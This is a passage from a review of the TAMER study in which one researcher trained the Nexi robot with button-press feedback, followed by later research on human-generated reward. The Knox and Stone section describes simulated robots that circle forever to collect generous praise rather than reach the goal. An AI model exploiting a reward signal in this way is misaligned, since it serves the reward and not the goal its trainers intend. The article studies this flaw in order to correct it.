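If the same holds for reward, Knox might have taught Nexi better from a screen showing the artifact's recorded position than by watching the room. The alarm was a much smaller step in that direction, since it sounded when the program had lost the artifact altogether but not when the recorded position was merely wrong. The comparison is only an analogy, though, because people in the maze study chose actions, whereas Knox judged them. A trainer who sees only a diagram might also miss an approaching wall. Knox and colleagues did not try a restricted view with Nexi.

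### What one trainer's day can establish

The study is good evidence that a physical robot can be trained with human feedback, since a single success is enough to show that. Its design makes most stronger conclusions hard to support.

Knox, the first author, was the only trainer. He knew how the program divided credit and what the state contained, and he had worked with colleagues on the 2012 prototype, in which Nexi learned two simpler behaviours. Knox and colleagues also thank three people for their support in operating the robot.

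The study also had no independent measure of success, such as the number of lines cleared in Tetris. Knox and colleagues described each behaviour in words and a diagram, but they do not say what a session had to achieve to count as successful. Presumably each session ended when Knox was satisfied, in which case the training times show how long that took. The researchers mention testing each behaviour after training but give no results. A simple test would have been to put the artifact at, say, 30 positions chosen in advance and have someone else count how often Nexi took the right action.

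Each behaviour also succeeded only once, so it is impossible to tell whether "look away" usually takes six minutes or whether that session went unusually well. The four successes in a row after the alarm are encouraging, but a run of four would happen one time in sixteen even if each session had only an even chance of succeeding.

The study had no control condition. Nobody taught Nexi the same behaviours by demonstration or with another learning algorithm, or timed a programmer writing them by hand. A programmer could probably write "go to" in a few lines, given the distance and the angle, but this doesn't count against a method meant to help people who cannot program. Knox and colleagues speculate that giving feedback takes less expertise and mental effort than controlling a robot directly, but the Nexi sessions did not test this.

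"Go to" took 27.3 active minutes to train, while the very similar "keep conversational distance" took 9.5. This drop can't simply be credited to the alarm. Knox and colleagues note that by then Knox also had another half day of experience and was using a teaching strategy that seemed to work better. The behaviours differed in difficulty as well. The two quickest to train, "toy tantrum" and "look away", are the two in which Nexi never drives forward.

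Magnetic control is the only behaviour that allows a before-and-after comparison, since training failed three times and then succeeded. But the alarm, the strategy and the extra practice all came between the third and fourth attempts, so this comparison can't separate their effects either. Teaching "go to" again at the end of the day would at least have ruled out differences between the behaviours as an explanation. Separating the other causes would have taken new trainers, some with the alarm and some without, because Knox could not undo his own practice.

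The strategy is the hardest of these to assess because Knox and colleagues left its description out of the paper to save space and referred readers to Knox's website. The University of Texas at Austin page lists the videos but doesn't describe the strategy, and no other publication seems to describe it either. The maps may contain a faint clue. The colour scale for "go to" runs from −3 to 3, while the scales for the four later behaviours run from −5 to 5. Knox may have begun pressing the buttons more often within a step, but the difference could equally reflect how the team chose to draw the maps.

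The instructions for the earlier Tetris experiment, on a supplementary site at the University of Texas at Austin, give an example of such advice. They suggest punishing anything related to a habit of the player's that the trainer dislikes. It is unknown whether Knox did anything similar with Nexi. This missing detail matters because people use feedback differently. Loftin and colleagues found in *Learning Something from Nothing* (2014) that some people give mostly praise and others mostly punishment. Anyone who repeated the Nexi study without the strategy might get training times closer to the 27 minutes of the first session than to the five or ten minutes of the later ones.

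### How the Media Lab presented the work

On 31 October 2013, the MIT Media Lab released a short video about the project. The accompanying text in *#69 TAMER* (2013) compares the method to training a pet and says that "a technically unskilled user can teach a robot tasks". The lab's project page, *Training a Robot using Positive and Negative Reinforcement*, describes a system that lets "ordinary, non-technical users" train a humanoid robot, and lists behaviours that Nexi had learned.

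This is a fair statement of purpose, and the Tetris volunteers had already shown that people who cannot program can train a TAMER learner in simulation. But it is misleading about the Nexi results, because a reader of the project page would naturally assume that ordinary users had taught Nexi the behaviours on the list, and no such user took part.

Knox and colleagues call their work a case study and present teaching by unskilled users as a goal for the field. They say that their evaluation is limited because the first author did the training, and that work with "numerous trainers and other task domains" will be critical to establishing how general their findings are.

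## Later tests of the study's limits, 2013 to 2026

Researchers have since examined several of the study's limits, usually one at a time and on a different machine. Most of the evidence concerns TAMER's assumptions that the learner can ignore later reward and that a trainer judges an action by a fixed standard.

### Myopic learning and generous trainers

Because TAMER is myopic, Knox had to teach Nexi the right action for each position of the artifact. A far-sighted learner might have worked out the route itself from praise given only for arriving. Knox and Stone ran a series of experiments on why far-sighted learning is difficult when the reward comes from a person.

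They first noticed that all previous systems of this kind discounted future rewards unusually steeply. Programmers who write their own reward rarely set the discount factor below 0.9, but several systems with live trainers had used 0.7 or 0.75. One used 0.99, but it acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept only about 13 per cent of its value.

Knox and Stone suspected the cause was that trainers tend to give more praise than punishment. In two earlier TAMER experiments, 45 of 46 trainers had done so, and the other had given equal amounts. Eight of the 45 were training Tetris-playing agents that could not clear ten lines a game.

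Generosity does little harm to a myopic learner, which only compares the actions available now. A far-sighted learner adds up everything it expects to receive. Suppose a simulated robot is learning to reach a goal, where the attempt ends. The trainer praises it whenever it turns towards the goal and often forgets to punish it for turning away, so walking in a circle earns an average of 0.5 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever is worth

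$$0.5 + 0.5(0.99) + 0.5(0.99)^2 + \dots = \frac{0.5}{1 - 0.99} = 50$$

If the goal is ten steps away, and the trainer gives 1 for each step and 10 for arriving, going there is worth less than 20, so the robot keeps circling. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit. With a discount factor of 1, the loop has infinite value, and no reward for arriving can match it.

To test this, they recruited 42 people online to train a simulated robot to cross a 30-square maze, with discount factors ranging from 0 to 1. The higher the factor, the less often the robot reached the goal. Of the 42 reward models, 35 contained at least one positive circuit. Even among trainers who mostly punished the robot, half created one. A trainer whose robot used a factor of 0.9 complained that only the punishment key had any effect.

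The remedy was to change what happened at the goal. The robot now reappeared at the start and went on collecting reward, so arriving no longer cut off the supply of praise. Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, combined this change with a far-sighted algorithm, VI-TAMER, in March 2013, some months before the Nexi paper appeared. VI-TAMER learns a reward model just as TAMER does, but then uses it to calculate the long-term value *V* of every state, by repeating the update

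$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Big[\hat{R}_H(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V(s')\Big]$$

Here γ is the discount factor and *T* is the probability that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s'*. In the maze, the program updated all 30 squares about 40 times during each step, so the values stayed current with the trainer's latest feedback.

Once the maze was made continuous, trainers succeeded about equally often at every discount factor below 1. Knox and Stone then started successfully trained robots from ten squares off the usual path, and 18 of the 19 with a factor of 0.99 reached the goal from all ten. When the path near the goal was blocked, 9 of those 19 found another way round, compared with 1 of the 14 with a factor of 0.9 and none with a lower factor. A myopic learner learns only what to do in each square, but the robots that found a detour had learned where the goal was.

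But VI-TAMER works only when the world is small enough to update in full and the result of each action is known. In larger problems, a program has to concentrate on states near the learner's current one. When Knox and Stone tried that in the same maze, the typical robot took 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. They suspected that the trainers' generosity with praise was again the cause. Every square starts with a value of 0, so praise makes visited squares look better than unvisited ones, and the robot stays near its starting point.

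Nexi's behaviours had no end point, which favours far-sighted learning. However, its floor was not a grid of 30 squares, and the trainer moved the artifact at will, which would be hard to capture in *T*. Knox and Stone recommended myopic learning for current applications and far-sighted learning as a subject for research. Their results therefore support their choice of myopic learning for Nexi, but also show that it had a real drawback.

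### Feedback that depends on how the learner behaves

TAMER treats each reward as a measurement of how good an action is in a given state. If the trainer's standard changes as the learner improves, the measurements will contradict each other. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested for this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), using a virtual dog that had to walk to a yellow square without stepping on green ones.

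They told online participants that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, participants moved a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and 50 (praise and treats). The dogs did not really learn. Each behaved as described for two rounds, and all took the detour in the third.

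In the first step of that third round, everyone therefore saw the dog take the same action in the same place. Participants who had been watching a bad dog gave the step an average of 9.8, those who had been watching an alright dog gave it −18.3, and those who had been watching a good dog gave it −10.8. People judged the step against what the dog usually did, which MacGlashan and colleagues call policy-dependent feedback.

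They proposed that such feedback resembles a quantity called the *advantage*:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

*Q* is the long-term value of taking the action and *V* is the value of carrying on as usual. Suppose crossing the green squares is worth 2, the detour 5 and the best route 8. The detour's advantage is 3 for a dog that usually crosses the green squares, −3 for a dog that usually takes the best route, and 0 for a dog that always takes the detour.

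The results only partly fit this formula. It predicts feedback near 0 for the dog that had been alright all along, but participants gave that dog the lowest average of the three, although its score did not differ significantly from the good dog's. The experiment is good evidence that the learner's past behaviour affects feedback, but much weaker evidence that people calculate anything like an advantage. Telling participants in advance how good the dog was may also have made the effect stronger than it would be in ordinary training.

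MacGlashan and colleagues then built COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), a learner designed for this kind of feedback. It keeps a probability for each action given what the robot senses, and has no reward model. Praise raises the probabilities of recent actions and punishment lowers them.

They compared it with TAMER on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, and chose TAMER because the Nexi study was the only success they knew of on a similar robot. Some conditions were harder than in the Nexi study. The TurtleBot located a pink ball and an orange-topped cylinder with its own camera, and the trainer could not see the image features it was using. It also chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so TAMER divided the credit for each press among about 18 actions.

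| Behaviour | What the robot should do | COACH | TAMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball following | Go to the ball | Learned | Learned |
| Push–pull | Approach a distant ball, back away from a near one | Learned | Learned |
| Hide | Back away from a near ball, turn away from a distant one | Learned | Learned |
| Alternate | Go back and forth between ball and cylinder | Learned | Failed |
| Cylinder navigation | Go to the cylinder, after following the ball there as a lure | Learned | Failed |

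Each behaviour took less than two minutes to train with COACH, including the time spent checking it. TAMER's failure on the last task was unsurprising, because its credit window covers less than a second. The trainer used the ball to lead the robot to the cylinder and then pressed a special +4 button, which in COACH reinforced what the robot had done while following the ball.

The other failure matters more for Nexi. TAMER kept forgetting earlier lessons, and MacGlashan and colleagues showed how praise could cause this. They used many rapid presses to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, and they also taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer praised it once, it drove forward.

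For example, suppose TAMER's model predicts a reward of 4 for staying still and 3 for moving forward. The trainer presses "good" once for staying still, which is worth 1. TAMER treats 1 as the correct value and moves its prediction towards it, say halfway, from 4 to 2.5. Moving forward now has the higher prediction. In COACH, the same press can only make staying still more likely.

Nexi's method had the same weakness in a milder form. Suppose Nexi has four examples of staying still in almost the same place, each with a reward of 5. It averages the nearest two and predicts about 5. If the trainer then praises it with a single press, the nearest two examples have rewards of 1 and 5, and the prediction drops to about 3. But Nexi stored its examples separately, so weak praise in one part of the floor would have had little effect on what it had learned elsewhere, whereas the TurtleBot's model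 used the same weights for every scene.

A familiar flaw in the comparison is that one of the authors trained the robot. The trainer deliberately praised less as the robot improved, which suits COACH and violates TAMER's assumption. TAMER might have done better with someone who kept praising at full strength. But an untrained user is also quite likely to praise less as a robot improves, and wouldn't expect this to make the robot worse.

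More recent data suggest the same conclusion. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, examined live ratings that 50 people gave learners in three virtual games. In the two longer games, the same person often gave very different ratings to similar behaviour. Ji and Chen attribute this to rising expectations, although inattention would also cause some of it.

### Telling the trainer more

The alarm that Knox's team added to Nexi suggests that trainers do better when they know more about the learner. In an experiment on trainer displays, first reported in 2013, Li and colleagues showed that the benefit depends on what the trainers are told.

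In the study, 51 people trained Tetris-playing agents for up to a week. One group used the ordinary TAMER screen. Another also saw a bar chart of the lines cleared in each game. A third saw a chart of the agent's uncertainty, which was high when the board looked unlike any that had received feedback. Li, Whiteson and colleagues give the fuller analysis in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*.

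Both charts led people to give significantly more feedback, and the uncertainty chart had the larger effect. Yet the players trained with that chart ended up clearing an average of 645 lines per game, compared with 927 for the ordinary screen and 1,242 for the performance chart. Neither difference from the ordinary screen was statistically significant, so the study does not show that either chart changes the players' final performance.

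Li and colleagues thought the uncertainty chart might be a distraction, with trainers pressing buttons just to bring the bars down. To test whether this could explain the scores, they took the ordinary group's feedback and added random praise and punishment where a trainer had given none. Adding it 25 per cent of the time produced players about as poor as the uncertainty group's. This makes the explanation plausible, but Li and colleagues simulated distracted trainers rather than observing them, and the simulated trainers matched the real ones less well later in training.

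Nexi's alarm carried less risk of this kind, since it gave Knox no score to improve.

A trainer can also be wrong about whether a robot is learning at all. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some of them, the robot followed a script and learned nothing, but its gaze and quick responses convinced people that it was adapting, and they adjusted their teaching to suit it. Knox knew when Nexi was learning because he had a button for switching learning on and off, but a visitor watching the robot's expressive face might not have known.

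### Other trainers and other robots

Nexi's face may have affected the feedback it received, since people might be kinder to a robot they find appealing. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, ran a pilot study with 14 people and a robot arm that had a tablet for a face. One face had large eyes set low, like a baby's, and the other had small eyes set high. Participants watched recordings of the robot trying to pick up a soft toy and pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval.

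Participants rated the baby-like face as clearly cuter. They also gave the robot with that face 2.65 times as much praise as punishment on average, compared with 1.71 for the other robot, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.061) in a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would double the p-value to about 0.12. The gripper also broke partway through the study, and no robot was learning from the feedback. The result justifies little more than running a larger study.

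Eggers and colleagues also tried a version of TAMER that randomly turns praise into punishment when a user seems too generous. This version needs a programmed reward to recognise misplaced praise, but interactive shaping is most useful where nobody has written one.

The best evidence about untrained trainers comes from a British primary school. In *Robots and Children that Learn Together*, Tarakli, Vinanzi and colleagues (2025) had children aged eight and nine teach French to small humanoid robots running TAMER. The robot chose one of three answers to a question on a tablet, and the child marked it correct or incorrect. In one game the robot matched words for body parts, and in the other it used words such as *la* and *les* to tell whether a noun was feminine, masculine or plural. Several robots worked in the classroom at once, with no hidden operator.

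The children marked vocabulary correctly 89 per cent of the time and grammar 74 per cent of the time. Teaching also seemed to help them remember the vocabulary. Two weeks later, those who had taught a robot scored 0.9 points higher than before the activity, while those who had practised alone scored 1.7 points lower. The grammar game showed no significant difference in retention, although Tarakli and colleagues emphasise it in their abstract. The final analysis included 53 of the 58 children who took part.

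This largely answers the objection that only experts had trained physical robots with TAMER. But the designers had removed nearly everything that made Nexi difficult to train. The robot and the child saw the same question, so they could not disagree about the state. The robot waited for an answer, so it did not have to divide credit among several actions. The vocabulary game had only five questions, and if each came up equally often in the 15 rounds, the robot had three tries at each, just enough to eliminate two wrong answers and reach the right one. The study shows that children can give usable feedback, but it does not show whether they could teach a robot to move around a room.

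### Demonstrations, corrections and comparisons

In recent work on teaching physical robots, people often do more than press two buttons. In August 2025, *Science Robotics* published a system by Luo, Xu and colleagues in which a person first demonstrates a task by steering a robot arm. The arm then practises, and the person takes over the controls when it goes wrong. A program that recognises success from camera images supplies the reward. The robots learned precise jobs, such as assembling parts, in one to two and a half hours. This is almost the reverse of the arrangement with Nexi, where a person supplied all the reward but did not steer the robot.

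A correction shows the robot what it should have done. When Knox punished Nexi for turning left, three other actions remained, and Nexi could try them in turn. A robot arm can move in countless ways, so it learns very little from being told that one movement was bad. Taking control of the robot also stops a mistake while it is happening, which Knox and colleagues had hoped to achieve in 2012 with feedback on intended actions. However, the person must be able to control the robot, and one attraction of the buttons was that they didn't require this.

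Corrections still need interpreting, because a person who steps in may only be preventing a worse outcome. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from 120 people and treated each person's path as better than the one the robot had planned, but not necessarily the best possible. One of Wang's methods also uses the timing of the intervention. It assumes that the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse until the person stepped in, so each earlier moment counts as better than the one after it. The corrected paths were particularly useful for working out what the person wanted, and the moments before the intervention gave strong predictions of when someone would step in.

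Comparisons are also the usual form of human feedback in training language models. A person reads two finished answers and picks the better one, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. In the standard formula, the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is $e^{r(A)}/(e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)})$, where *r* is the score. Only the difference between the scores matters, so a judge who is generous to both answers does not affect the result. The judge also sees each answer whole, so there is no reaction time to allow for. A button press instead rates something a learner did a moment ago, on a scale that may drift. Ji and Chen describe ratings and comparisons as separate approaches and offer a way to convert ratings into comparisons, using only ratings given within the same five seconds, when the person's standard has had little time to change. Eggers and colleagues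 write that many systems of the kind used for language models have incorporated algorithms like TAMER, but they do not describe one. Both approaches clearly use a learned model that predicts human judgement and then stands in for the person. This resemblance does not establish that the training of language models descends from TAMER.
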